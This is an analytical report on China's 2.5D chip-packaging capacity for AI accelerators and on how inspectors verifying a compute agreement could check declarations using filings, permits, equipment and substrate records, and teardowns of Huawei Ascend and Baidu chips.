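Tongfu Microelectronics, based in Nantong, has a stronger record in high-performance processors than most Chinese packagers because it works for AMD, the American chip designer. DIGITIMES's *Tongfu Microelectronics profit jumps on AI chip packaging, AMD demand* attributed its strong 2025 results to demand for AI and automotive chips and called AMD a key customer. But AMD sells processors for ordinary computers and servers as well as accelerators, and Tongfu's revenue from AMD is not enough to determine which of these it packaged. Some of the chips may also leave China after packaging, so an agreement would have to specify whether China's total includes chips that a foreign company sends there only to be packaged.

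In January 2026 Tongfu announced that it would raise up to 4.4 billion yuan by selling new shares to selected investors. In April, Tongfu's board reduced the maximum to 4.22 billion. The original plan divided the money as follows, with the last row calculated as the remainder:

| Use | Total investment, million yuan | From the share sale, million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 888 | 800 |
| Cars and other new applications | 1,100 | 1,055 |
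| Wafer-level packaging | 743 | 695 |
| High-performance computing and communications, plus working capital and loan repayments | – | 1,850 |

Only the computing and communications project looks likely to include large AI processors. It was to receive less than 1,850 million yuan, or 42 percent of the planned total, because that amount also had to cover working capital and loan repayments. Some of the project's funding would also go to communications chips.

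Tongfu's memory project appears to have the largest capacity. The brokerage Huajin Securities (华金证券) puts it at 849,600 wafers a year, or 70,800 a month, in *拟募资不超 44 亿元，聚焦存储/汽车电子/晶圆级封测/高性能计算等领域* (2026). By wafer count alone, it would seem more than four times as large as SJ Semiconductor's largest project with a published figure, which would add 16,000 multi-chip wafers a month.

Tongfu plans to invest about 1,050 yuan per wafer of annual memory capacity, while SJ Semiconductor plans to invest about 44,000 yuan per wafer of annual multi-chip capacity. Counting SJ Semiconductor's 80,000 bumping wafers a month equally would lower its figure to about 7,300 yuan, still seven times Tongfu's. Packaging memory means thinning wafers and stacking dies, and Tongfu's project needs far less equipment per wafer than a 2.5D line. Inspectors could use investment per wafer as a rough test. They would have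 a reason to visit if a company declared a cheap line as 2.5D capacity or an expensive one as ordinary memory packaging.

Some evidence suggests that Tongfu packages Chinese accelerators in 2.5D. It has experience with AMD's processors, it is investing in high-performance computing, and SJ Semiconductor names it as a competitor in multi-chip packaging. However, TrendForce's *China's OSATs Step Up* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian News that the four projects mainly expand existing processes. The strategic customers it names are AMD and BYD, a Chinese carmaker, and neither is a Chinese accelerator designer. If SJ Semiconductor's claimed market share is correct, Tongfu is also unlikely to have had large 2.5D sales in 2024.

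Public evidence does not establish that Tongfu makes 2.5D packages in volume for Chinese accelerators. It may do so, since one of its existing processes could be 2.5D and the market has grown since 2024. An estimate of national capacity should list Tongfu as a possible site, without a capacity figure.

In the prospectus for Tongfu's share sale, *2026 年度向特定对象发行 A 股股票募集说明书* (2026), the directors accept legal liability for false statements. According to the same page, neither the securities regulator nor the stock exchange guarantees that the information is true, so official approval of the sale would not make Tongfu's figures more certain.

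### Huatian, Forehope and the wave of announcements

Huatian Technology is spending 3 billion yuan to expand its advanced packaging subsidiary in Nanjing. According to TrendForce, the project is for memory products, including the controller chips in solid-state drives. It will use fan-out packaging, the general method behind JCET's XDFOI, for products unrelated to accelerators.

Forehope Electronic has announced a 10.3-billion-yuan site in Yuyao, near Ningbo. One of its four main lines will be for 2.5D packaging, and the others will do bumping, flip-chip packaging (in which the die sits face down on the substrate) and wire bonding (the traditional method of connecting chips with fine wires). Construction will take eight years, so spending will average about 1.3 billion yuan a year. Forehope plans to package car controllers, analogue chips and AI processors for edge devices (equipment outside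 data centres, such as cameras or robots), so even the 2.5D line may produce few of the large accelerators that an agreement would probably cover.

TrendForce counted nearly ten such projects between May and July 2026, worth almost 40 billion yuan. The budgets it gives add up to 36.1 billion. It describes two projects as mainly for AI servers and high-performance computing, JCET's and one by a subsidiary of Union Semiconductor in Hefei, and these make up 15.3 billion, or 42 percent, of that sum. Forehope's mixed site makes up another 10.3 billion, and the remaining 10.5 billion is for memory, cars, display drivers and other products. The count seems to omit SJ Semiconductor's two new projects, because their combined 19.8 billion yuan would take the total well above 40 billion.

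### A published capacity table

Companies can publish much more than JCET and Tongfu do. Silicon Integrity, a packager founded in 2020 with plants in Nanjing and Yangzhou, has applied to list in Hong Kong. Its draft listing document gives capacity, output and utilisation for each plant, as well as revenue and typical prices for most package types.

| Plant and year | Designed capacity, million packages | Output, million packages | Utilisation |
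|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing, 2022 | 2,697 | 1,029 | 38.1% |
| Nanjing, 2023 | 4,014 | 2,499 | 62.3% |
| Nanjing, 2024 | 5,582 | 4,314 | 77.3% |
| Nanjing, 2025 | 6,411 | 5,417 | 84.5% |
| Yangzhou, from July 2025 | 63 | 43 | 69.0% |

This looks close to what an inspector would want from a declaration. The company explains that it calculates designed capacity by multiplying estimated operating hours by estimated packages per hour. It also publishes prices, which allow a useful check. For example, ball grid array packages, which connect to a circuit board through a grid of solder balls, brought in 244 million yuan in 2024 and usually sold for 2.8 to 3.7 yuan each. That implies between 66 and 87 million packages, a much narrower range than the fourfold one for SJ Semiconductor's wafers.

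The capacity table adds all products together, which hides changes in accelerator output. The Nanjing plant makes everything from tiny packages for Bluetooth chips, which sell for 0.1 to 0.2 yuan, to 2.5D packages. Finishing a million more accelerators in 2025 would have raised its output by 0.02 percent and left the published utilisation at 84.5 percent.

Silicon Integrity's sales of 2.5D and 3D packages were 603,000 yuan in 2024 and 244,000 yuan in 2025, or about 0.02 percent of its packaging revenue that year. Yet the company describes itself as capable of mass production in 2.5D and 3D. This can be true despite the low sales, because revenue reflects what customers bought rather than what the line can produce. A useful declaration would need a table as detailed as Silicon Integrity's, with a separate row for each product the agreement covers.

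### What companies count as advanced packaging

Silicon Integrity counts the Bluetooth packages as "advanced packaging", a term with no fixed boundary in company filings. Tongfu's *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票方案的论证分析报告* (2026), its justification for the share sale, cites a government catalogue of industries that the state wants to encourage. The entry includes several long-established package types, such as ball grid arrays and pin grid arrays. Companies have a reason to use broad categories when the state and investors favour the technology.

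Market estimates give an idea of how broad the term "advanced packaging" is. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan puts China's advanced packaging market at 96.7 billion yuan in 2024. SJ Semiconductor's claimed 85 percent share implies a mainland 2.5D market of about 2.3 billion yuan that year. The figures come from different consultancies whose definitions may not match, but together they suggest that 2.5D was only 2 or 3 percent of what the industry sold as advanced packaging.

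Capacity figures mix products in the same way. TrendForce reported that Mingtai Electronic, a packager in Chengdu, expects a 500-million-yuan expansion to add advanced packaging capacity for more than 10 billion devices a year. That is at most 0.05 yuan of investment per device of annual capacity, so the devices can only be small, cheap chips. Another company, HKC, plans a monthly capacity of "20 million 12-inch-equivalent packaged chips" for cars and power supplies. The unit combines 12-inch wafers with packages in a way no one could check.

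The terms "AI" and "2.5D" are not enough to identify packaging for data-centre processors. Early in 2026 Silicon Integrity had capacity for 1,500 wafers a month on a process for optical modules, which carry data between machines in AI data centres. It has also developed a multi-die package for a customer's "AI accelerator", a chip for consumer devices. The package measures only 11.82 by 11.02 millimetres, less than a sixth of the area of the H100's processor die alone, and nearly 500 would fit on a 12-inch wafer. A treaty that limited "AI accelerators in 2.5D packages" would count this product the same as a data-centre processor. A definition that requires high-bandwidth memory would probably exclude it.

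Lines for other products matter too, because some of their machines could move to 2.5D work, like those on the idle smartphone lines mentioned earlier. Silicon Integrity uses the same main types of machine for wafer-level packaging as for 2.5D and 3D, including equipment for lithography, plating and temporary wafer bonding. Switching would take further steps, and customers would have to approve the result. A declaration should record what each line makes now and, separately, which shared machines could be switched, since counting those machines as current accelerator capacity would overstate it and omitting them would hide a way it might expand.

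### From announcement to shipped product

Announced investment is also a poor measure of capacity because new plants take time to start production. JCET's plant in Lingang is for car chips, not accelerators, but it shows the usual stages. JCET had finished the building by its half-year results for 2025, but in October it was still fitting out the cleanrooms and moving in equipment. According to TrendForce, the company announced on 31 December that the production line had passed qualification, trials that show it can make products to the required standard. Yicai reported that the plant began operating in March 2026.

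A satellite image from the summer of 2025 could have shown a completed factory that was unable to package chips. Someone who then read about JCET's new AI packaging plant in Lingang might also have confused it with that factory, because both are in the same district. Precise addresses in a declaration would prevent this confusion.

Even after a packaging line works and has customers, it produces almost no accelerators while each customer tests its own product in the new package. Silicon Integrity says that developing a substantially new package can add six to twelve months to a project. By early 2026 it had checked its silicon-interposer and silicon-bridge processes internally and was discussing them with several Chinese designers of graphics processors, but it expected samples and customer tests only in the second half of the year.

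Sales then take time to build. JCET Microelectronics began production in 2024, earned only about 7 million yuan a month in revenue in the first half of 2025, and reached stable volume production by early 2026. If JCET's new plant in Lingang takes equally long after its first phase is complete in late 2028, it may not produce large volumes until about 2030. Analysts who included its budget in an estimate of Chinese capacity in 2026 would be counting that capacity about four years too early.

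Because of these long delays, an inspectorate can also use announcements to learn where to look well before a plant can contribute to a breach. If China declared its packaging sites in 2029 and left out a plant that JCET had announced to its shareholders in 2026, the omission would be easy to find. This works only if the owner has to tell investors about large projects, which a privately owned company with its own packaging line may not have to do.

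## What can be seen of captive lines from outside

Huawei is the most important company that could build a packaging line without telling investors. It designs the Ascend accelerators and has no public shareholders. Outsiders learn about its packaging from journalists' unnamed sources, analysts who track machine purchases, and documents published by local governments. As of early December 2026, these sources do not appear to have revealed a 2.5D line that Huawei itself owns. Reporters have described lines at its partners and at Chinese memory makers, based on evidence ranging from official documents to market gossip.

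### Huawei and its partners

The most detailed account concerns SJ Semiconductor. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei’s mission to boost China’s tech prowess* reports that Huawei engineers arrived in Jiangyin in 2022 to help the company improve its packaging for Huawei's AI processors. An executive with knowledge of the matter told the outlet that the engineers came from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit. Neither company responded to the outlet's questions. SJ Semiconductor's financial accounts are consistent with the report. Multi-chip revenue rose sharply in 2023, and the largest customer's share of total revenue rose from 41 to 69 percent. But the accounts do not identify that customer as Huawei, and SJ Semiconductor is a separate listed company, so its line may depend on Huawei's orders without being captive.

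Nikkei Asia's sources also put SJ Semiconductor's peak capacity at roughly one-tenth of TSMC's. If they meant TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024, about 37,500 wafers a month on Epoch AI's benchmarks, SJ Semiconductor could process about 3,750 a month. Its 2024 revenue implies about 4,100 a month at the assumed price of 40,000 yuan per wafer. The two estimates come from unrelated evidence, so their closeness supports that price, but only weakly, because the sources did not specify a date and TSMC's capacity more than doubled during 2024. One-tenth of TSMC's capacity a year earlier would be only 1,450 wafers a month.

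Quliang Electronics, a little-known packager in the south-eastern city of Quanzhou, may be closer to a captive line. In January 2022, Nikkei Asia's *Huawei bets big on chip packaging to counter U.S. clampdown* cited four people familiar with the matter who said Quliang was expanding quickly to put Huawei's packaging designs into production and to try out some of its chip-stacking methods. With four sources, the report is fairly firm evidence that the companies worked together in 2022, but it can't support a capacity figure for 2026, because trials may never lead to volume production and chip stacking can mean several things besides 2.5D.

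According to the same article, Huawei was also working with BOE, a display maker, on assembling chips on large panels instead of round wafers. The capacity of such a line would not naturally be measured in wafers per month, so a declaration form that covered only wafer capacity could miss it.

Evidence of packaging plants that Huawei itself runs is much vaguer. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, argued that Huawei wants to own the production of processor dies, memory and packaging, but named no packaging site. Nikkei Asia wrote that packaging plants supported by Huawei were spreading across China, but did not name them either.

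The Huawei site with the most press coverage is a wafer fab, a factory that builds circuits on blank wafers. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report about a line in Shenzhen for phone and Ascend processors. Two days later, TechNode's *Huawei reportedly building mega facility in Shenzhen* (2025) described what appears to be the same site but credited Wccftech, a hardware news website. Readers could mistake such repeated coverage for independent confirmation, and none of it concerns packaging.

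Huawei's technical work shows that the company has packaging expertise, but not where production takes place. *Huawei Reveals Hybrid Bonding Process For The Kirin 2026’s 3D Stacking Design* (Sohail, 2026) describes a Huawei paper on hybrid bonding for a phone processor. *Huawei bypasses 3D NAND limits with 122TB AI SSD packaging breakthrough* (DIGITIMES) covers the company's use of its own packaging technology in storage drives. Huawei could have developed both processes and left production to a partner.

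Shareholdings provide further leads. Huawei's investment arms have backed more than 60 semiconductor companies, including HHCK, a maker of packaging materials, according to a Nikkei report that TrendForce summarised in November 2025. Treating them all as captive would go too far, because Huawei reportedly takes no direct part in the investments these companies make.

### SMIC and the memory makers

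SMIC makes processor dies for Ascend accelerators, so a 2.5D line of its own would bring most of the production into one company. In February 2026, DIGITIMES's *SMIC reportedly sets up advanced packaging research institute in Shanghai* cited market sources who said SMIC's chairman had attended the institute's opening ceremony. Zuhair's *China’s SMIC Is Expanding Advanced Packaging Efforts by Establishing a Research Center* repeated the report and added that SMIC had no viable 2.5D or 3D packaging to offer. The institute probably exists, because a ceremony with a named guest is easy to check. But it may process only a few trial wafers, and no comparable report describes a volume production line.

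The firmest evidence of a captive line concerns CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM, the type of memory inside HBM. Bloomberg's *Parent of China’s CXMT to Invest $2.4 Billion in New Chip Plant* (2024), citing official documents from a Shanghai government website, reports that CXMT's parent, Innotron, planned to spend at least 17.1 billion yuan on a packaging plant that would start production in mid-2026. The plant would make through-silicon vias, which HBM needs, and have capacity for 30,000 "units" a month. A unit is almost certainly a wafer, because the investment comes to about 47,500 yuan per unit of annual capacity, which is close to the 44,000 yuan per wafer in SJ Semiconductor's plans and far too much for a single memory package.

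Even at full production, this plant might not finish any accelerators, because another line must join its memory stacks to processors. A declaration that added the plant's 30,000 wafers to the country's 2.5D capacity would overstate how many accelerators China could make.

Reports on three other memory makers are less specific, describing only early work or expectations and giving no capacity figures. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC partners with CXMT for HBM* cites a 2024 Reuters report that Wuhan Xinxin was developing packaging methods for HBM. YMTC, a flash memory maker, was likely to concentrate on HBM assembly, according to *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, also from Tom's Hardware. Nikkei Asia learned that SwaySure, a Shenzhen memory maker supported by Huawei, was exploring HBM.

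### Leads from the US Entity List

The US Entity List is a possible guide to hidden plants. In December 2024, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, announced 140 additions. SwaySure joined the list that month, as did SiEn, a Qingdao chipmaker that had also received help from Huawei, according to Nikkei Asia. In January 2025, the department added 25 more companies based in China and two in Singapore, according to AJOT's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*. Taiwan News reported that the department's reasons included a risk that goods would reach Huawei.

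A listing is evidence that US officials suspected a connection, but it does not establish what a company's buildings contain. SJ Semiconductor joined the list in 2020, two years before Huawei's engineers reportedly arrived, so their work cannot have been the reason. Absence from the list is even weaker evidence, since CXMT was still not on it in September 2025. Patel and colleagues, who regarded CXMT as China's HBM champion, complained about the omission. A listed company can also reappear under a new name, as one industry executive told Nikkei Asia.

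### Buildings and permits

Satellite images can show when a building went up and how large it is, but size is a poor guide to what happens inside. Silicon Integrity, the packager that publishes a capacity table, provides an example in its September 2025 environmental report for a new plant in Nanjing. The company is a contract packager, but a captive line with the same processes would ordinarily need similar paperwork.

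According to Silicon Integrity's environmental report, the main production building has 50,507 square metres on three floors, so its roof covers roughly 17,000 square metres. The company plans to use the ground floor and leave the other two empty. An analyst who measured the roof and multiplied by three would overestimate the area in use threefold. An analyst could also underestimate capacity if a company adds machines to an existing building, as Amkor did to triple the 2.5D capacity of its K5 factory in South Korea, according to TrendForce.

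The environmental report gives the plant's coordinates and much that an image cannot show, including a workforce of 800 and a planned annual output of 18,000 wafers of 2.5D products and 300 million other packages. It also says the project's name includes "artificial intelligence" because the company will use AI to guide cutting machines, inspect products and schedule production. This plant's products are partly for AI computing too, but a search of permits for the term could also find plants that make no such products.

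The public version omits most of what an inspector would want. Silicon Integrity left the tables of machines, materials and energy blank and removed the descriptions of each process. The pollution calculations still contain some useful numbers. The company expects to put 6.17 tonnes of copper a year into its plating baths, but only 0.375 tonnes, or 6 percent, will end up on wafers. Most of the rest will leave as spent solution.

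Even the copper on the wafers gives only a rough estimate of output. The plant has two bumping processes, and the planned thicknesses imply about 6 grams of copper per wafer for the first and 15 grams for the second. The same 0.375 tonnes of copper could therefore cover about 67,000 wafers with the first process or about 25,000 with the second.

Radiation rules create a more specific trace, because packagers use X-ray machines to inspect joints hidden under the dies. 无锡市数据局's *关于华进半导体封装先导技术研发中心有限公司新建2台工业CT装置项目环境影响报告表的批复* (2025), a decision by the city of Wuxi's data bureau, approves two X-ray scanners at a packaging research centre. It gives their model and power rating, and the floor each will stand on. Minor works can also leave a record. In 2024, SK hynix's Chongqing subsidiary filed a report that included coordinates for a 2.1-million-yuan boiler refit at its packaging and testing site.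 SK hynix is a South Korean memory maker, so this report covers a captive line.

These documents describe what an owner intends to build or install, not what it later produces. The government that would submit the declaration also controls which permits the public can see. A line at a politically sensitive company might have no public permit, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that the line doesn't exist.

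### Why a wafer fab is easier to recognise

A fab builds many layers of transistors and wiring, so each wafer passes through the same kinds of machine repeatedly. A 2.5D line adds only a few layers, so it needs less space, less power and fewer machines per wafer. It can occupy part of a factory that also does other work.

Silicon Integrity's plan suggests that a line large enough to matter to an agreement could fit inside an ordinary-looking plant. The company plans to produce 1,500 2.5D wafers a month on the same floor as 300 million other packages a year. At the 20 packages per wafer assumed earlier, that would be enough for 360,000 accelerators a year before losses. However, the company lists the 2.5D output under bumping and may do some of the assembly elsewhere.

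The largest packaging plants are easy to see from above, but an analyst might well mistake a captive plant as large as TSMC's at Zhunan for a fab.

Electricity is more helpful. A large fab usually needs its own high-voltage substation, which stands in the open, visible from above, but Silicon Integrity describes its consumption as small and plans to put its transformers inside a utility building. Local authorities sometimes publish a factory's planned consumption. In 2025, Quanzhou's industry bureau reviewed a factory for ceramic powders and substrates with a planned consumption of 73.8 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 8.4 megawatts. A similar review for Quliang, in the same city, would help to show how much it was expanding. But many kinds of factory use that much electricity, so the figure alone could not identify a packaging line.

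The contents of wastewater are more informative than its volume. One treatment plant in Silicon Integrity's development zone receives wastewater from both TSMC and Huatian, so its total flow reflects both a foundry's production and a packager's. Bumping uses baths of nickel, tin and silver, and Silicon Integrity plans to install meters that continuously measure nickel and silver at the workshop outlet. Their readings would rise and fall with bumping activity, but they would cover all bumped products, not only accelerators.

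How well the equipment test works depends on the type of interposer. A silicon-interposer line uses many of the same kinds of machine as a fab, but it makes no transistors, so it does not need ion implanters, which alter silicon's electrical properties. An outsider would need a full list of machines to use this difference. Knowing about some of the lithography and plating machines would not be enough. A line for organic interposers is easier to mistake for ordinary packaging. Official industry codes do not separate the two either, since they class Silicon Integrity's plant as "integrated circuit manufacturing".

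Packaging is therefore harder to recognise when the line is small, shares a building or uses organic interposers. A large plant for silicon interposers could be about as easy to spot as a fab, but it would be hard to tell the two apart.

### Hiring and machine purchases

Job advertisements can show which skills a company wants and where it wants them. For Huawei, the public evidence is about recruitment in general. Nikkei Asia reported in 2022 that the company was trying to hire experts from the Taiwanese packager ASE, and later that it had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at firms such as TSMC and Intel. Huawei sent these engineers to support its production partners across China. If it advertised for a packaging engineer in Jiangyin, the job could therefore be at SJ Semiconductor rather than on one of Huawei's own lines.

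Machine purchases are harder to hide than job titles, and they have revealed a lot about Huawei's fabs. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on wafer-making equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some of the same types of machine can make interposers, so dividing the total between fabs and packaging would require a list of the machines and their destinations.

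The date of a purchase also may not show when a machine went into use. Patel and colleagues found that Chinese companies bought years' worth of equipment before new export controls took effect, so a machine that arrived in 2024 might have stayed in its crate until 2026. Purchases through shell companies and re-exports through other countries also obscure who bought a machine and where it went.

Bonding machines would be a more specific sign of packaging. The US restricts sales to China of some advanced bonding machines for HBM, such as those from the South Korean company Hanmi. But Patel and colleagues thought that packagers could run older machines more slowly at little extra cost, so a line could be working without the newest model. Asia Times described China's packaging industry as relatively immune to US technology controls. Analysts would have no licence records for equipment that doesn't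 need a licence.

Chinese toolmakers are now entering this market. Naura and AMEC, two of the country's largest, were expanding into packaging machinery along with HuaHai Qingke, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *China’s Advanced Packaging Push* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reported that the largest Chinese equipment makers were buying their way into hybrid bonding. Naura and the Chinese company Maxwell are also working on tools for assembling HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

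Foreign sales records become less useful for checking a declaration once Chinese firms sell the same machines. Suppose foreign suppliers sold ten bonding machines to a company in China. If no Chinese firm made such machines, the company's line could have at most ten, apart from any bought second-hand or through intermediaries. If Chinese firms also sell them, the line could have forty or a hundred. The foreign record then gives only a minimum, which is of little use for detecting a government that declares too few.

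The reports of Chinese toolmakers' plans do not give sales figures, so foreign records may still cover much of the equipment in older lines. Naura and AMEC presumably keep delivery records that are at least as detailed. But both companies are under Chinese jurisdiction, so outsiders cannot obtain those records without the cooperation of the state whose declaration an inspector would be checking.

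### Substrate deliveries

Substrates would be a better guide to output than machines, because each finished accelerator sits on one. A packager that receives 100,000 large substrates in a year cannot have finished more than 100,000 accelerators from those deliveries, and it would need to explain a declared output far below that number. Regular deliveries to an address with no declared packaging line would be a strong reason to inspect it.

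AI accelerators use flip-chip ball grid array (FCBGA) substrates, but so do server processors, network switches and some car chips. An analyst would need to know the substrates' dimensions and number of layers to pick out the ones for accelerators. Even then, some of those substrates would go into storage or into packages that failed.

Outsiders have little access to such records, and import data will cover a shrinking share of supply. Leading Interconnect Semiconductor, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese company Zhen Ding, has broken ground on a project in Shenzhen worth at least 12 billion yuan that will add four factories for high-end FCBGA substrates, including ones for AI, according to DIGITIMES's *Leading Interconnect Semiconductor starts Shenzhen advanced packaging substrate plant* (2026). Customers can take two to four years to approve a substrate for a high-performance processor, so the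 new factories will probably not displace existing suppliers immediately. As they gradually displace them, fewer substrates will pass through foreign customs, where they could be counted.

### Unknown lines and unknown output

On this evidence, an inspectorate may know that a line exists but not how much it produces, or it may not know about the line at all.

| Operator | What the evidence supports | What is known of output |
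|---|---|---|
| SJ Semiconductor, with Huawei's reported help | A working 2.5D line | A broad range from its revenue |
| Innotron, CXMT's parent | An official plan for a plant that can stack memory | Planned capacity only |
| Quliang | Packaging work for Huawei in 2022; 2.5D unconfirmed | Nothing |
| SMIC | A research institute, probably without a volume line | Nothing |
| YMTC and Wuhan Xinxin | Early work on HBM assembly | Nothing |
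| Huawei itself | An ambition to own packaging, but no known site | Nothing |

Output can be uncertain even when the sites are public, as it is for CXMT's fabs. Notebookcheck put their combined output in 2026 at roughly 200,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30 percent DRAM memory market share by 2030* cited unofficial reports that imply about 300,000. Because the operator is known, access to its production records could resolve the difference.

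Better records from known sites would not reveal an undeclared line. Suppose inspectors estimate that the known 2.5D lines together process between 8,000 and 12,000 wafers a month. If an unknown line processes another 5,000, the true total is at least 13,000, which is outside their range. Studying the known lines more closely would narrow the range, but it would still omit the unknown line's wafers. Inspectors would have to search for that line through the materials and equipment it needs, such as substrates, processor dies and X-ray scanners.

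Outside observers could also start from Huawei's products. According to Li's *Huawei Ascend 950 to feature in-house HBM in 2026*, Huawei planned to use HBM it had developed itself in the Ascend 950PR from early 2026. If it did, one plant must have stacked that memory, and the same plant or another must have joined it to the processor. Public reports do not appear to identify either plant, but anyone who can obtain one of the accelerators can open it and look for clues.

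## What teardowns show, and which accelerators need 2.5D packaging

Commercial laboratories take chips apart and sell their findings. TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, has taken apart several Chinese accelerators. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that publishes Patel and colleagues' work, announced its own laboratory in June 2026. Teardowns can show what kind of packaging a product uses, and so whether it belongs in a count of 2.5D packages.

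### How a laboratory takes a package apart

Technicians first photograph the package, record its markings and X-ray it to see the number and position of the dies before damaging anything. Computed tomography, which combines X-rays from many angles, gives a three-dimensional picture. They then open the package, cut through it, polish the cut face and examine it under an electron microscope, which usually lets them tell a silicon interposer from an organic one. They can also strip a die one layer at a time. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes using X-rays, cross-sections and layer-by-layer removal to work out the structure of a twelve-die memory stack from Micron.

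The laboratory measures a processor die's smallest features to find out which foundry made it, because each manufacturing process has its own dimensions. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. Its rows of logic cells were 228 nanometres high, compared with 252 for SMIC's previous process and 240 for a similar TSMC process. Such measurements come from a handful of cuts, which can miss their targets. The team aimed one cut at the graphics processor but hit a block of memory cells beside it, and realised this only after a chemical analysis.

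Memory is often easier to identify because its makers mark it. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung part numbers in one version of the Kirin 9030. In their samples of a more expensive version, some memory came from Samsung and some from CXMT. The CXMT package carried a date code for week 45 of 2025 (early November), and its die size matched the known density of CXMT's process.

The same methods work on accelerators. TechInsights opened Nvidia's B200, found eight memory stacks, each with eight dies made by SK Hynix, and identified the package as TSMC's CoWoS-L, according to National Law Review's *TechInsights Releases Initial Findings of its NVIDIA Blackwell HGX B200 Platform Teardown*.

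### The Ascend 910B and 910C

Huawei's original Ascend 910 had one compute die, one die for input and output, four stacks of HBM and two dummy dies, according to Tom's Hardware. Photographs of its successor, the 910B, showed a different compute die with fewer cores. The outlet wrote that SMIC had allegedly made it.

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reported that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others later obtained contained TSMC dies. Huawei had bought the wafers through another company, Sophgo. But the paper's estimates of Ascend production also include SMIC dies, so the samples probably missed part of the output.

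TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had finished its initial analyses of the 910C. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TechInsights had found processor dies made by TSMC and HBM2E, an older generation of memory, from Samsung and SK Hynix. A longer copy of the story, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that the Samsung and SK Hynix memory came from different samples, so a teardown of either sample alone would have identified only one memory supplier.

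A 910C contains two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. It appears to have eight memory stacks, based on Patel and colleagues' calculation that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million packages. Public accounts of the teardowns do not establish whether the two halves share one interposer. If each half has its own, an inspector's count of interposers would be double the number of accelerators.

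### The Ascend 950

No laboratory appears to have published a teardown of the Ascend 950 by early December 2026, although one version, the 950PR, was in mass production in the first quarter. The best public evidence of its layout is a photograph that supposedly shows a 950PR. Epoch AI interprets the photograph as showing two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres with smaller dies on either side, probably for input and output.

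The large modules above and below the 950PR's compute dies seem to be memory, but they are too far from the dies to be HBM. Epoch AI therefore thinks the chip uses something close to LPDDR, the lower-bandwidth memory found in phones, or possibly a custom design. Huawei calls the memory HBM, and TrendForce gives its name as HiBL 1.0. The published bandwidth supports Epoch AI's interpretation, since the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the older 910C.

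The other version, the 950DT, has the same compute dies and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, so it almost certainly uses true HBM. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki lists four dies for it instead of two, but both counts could be correct if the post included the input and output dies.

It is unclear who makes the 950DT's memory. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM. In late November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its supplier. Huawei has reportedly told some customers to find their own HBM (Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*), so two accelerators with the same model number could contain memory from different makers.

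### Who packaged it, and when

None of the published Ascend findings includes the packager's name or a packaging date. The dies establish only the earliest date that packaging could have happened. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC responded to the 910C results by saying that the die was the same one the laboratory had analysed in October 2024, and that the company had since stopped making and selling these chips. Huawei had a stock of such dies, so a packager could have assembled the accelerator many months after the dies were made.

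A date code on the memory has the same weakness, especially if the memory has already been in another package. Patel and colleagues described a scheme in which a Taiwanese packager joined HBM to a cheap processor die, probably with weak solder, so that buyers in China could remove the memory and reuse it. A treaty that counted every package containing a processor and HBM as an accelerator would wrongly include these packages.

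TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026) compares two versions of Baidu's P800 accelerator, one in a Samsung 2.5D package and one in a package made in China. Both fit the same circuit board, but their interposers, resin and substrates differ. A laboratory with a sample from every declared line might therefore be able to recognise an accelerator packaged elsewhere.

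The public summary does not name the Chinese packager. SJ Semiconductor is the most likely candidate, because the package has a silicon interposer and the company claims most of the mainland's 2.5D sales. This is an inference from market share, and a captive packaging line could have done the work instead.

Huawei has also used more than one packaging source. TechInsights' *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis* found that two versions of a Huawei server processor contained the same dies but came from different countries and used different packaging technologies. If Huawei did this with an accelerator, records from Chinese packaging lines would omit every unit packaged abroad. Such records would also omit the P800s in Samsung packages.

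### Which Chinese accelerators use 2.5D

Each generation of an accelerator needs its own entry because the packaging can change, as it did with Baidu's chips. TechInsights found a silicon interposer joining the first Kunlun processor to two HBM stacks (*Baidu Kunlun1-T AI Processor with Samsung I-Cube 2.5D Package Technology*). It found that the second generation was a single TSMC die on an ordinary board (*Baidu Kunlun II A2S1CAXGA SoC Packaging Quick Look Analysis*). The P800 uses 2.5D packaging again.

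None of these teardowns covers a data-centre accelerator from Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba or Moore Threads. There is indirect evidence that Cambricon and Alibaba need 2.5D packaging, because Epoch AI expects both to compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM, and a processor with HBM needs dense connections to it. TechInsights' *Moore Threads Chunxiao GPU TSMC N7 FinFET HKMG CMOS Process* examines a graphics chip, which may be packaged quite differently from Moore Threads' data-centre products.

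| Accelerator | Package | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910B and 910C | 2.5D with HBM | Laboratory teardowns |
| Huawei 950DT | Almost certainly 2.5D with HBM | Published bandwidth |
| Huawei 950PR | Several dies, probably without HBM; 2.5D unconfirmed | One unofficial photograph |
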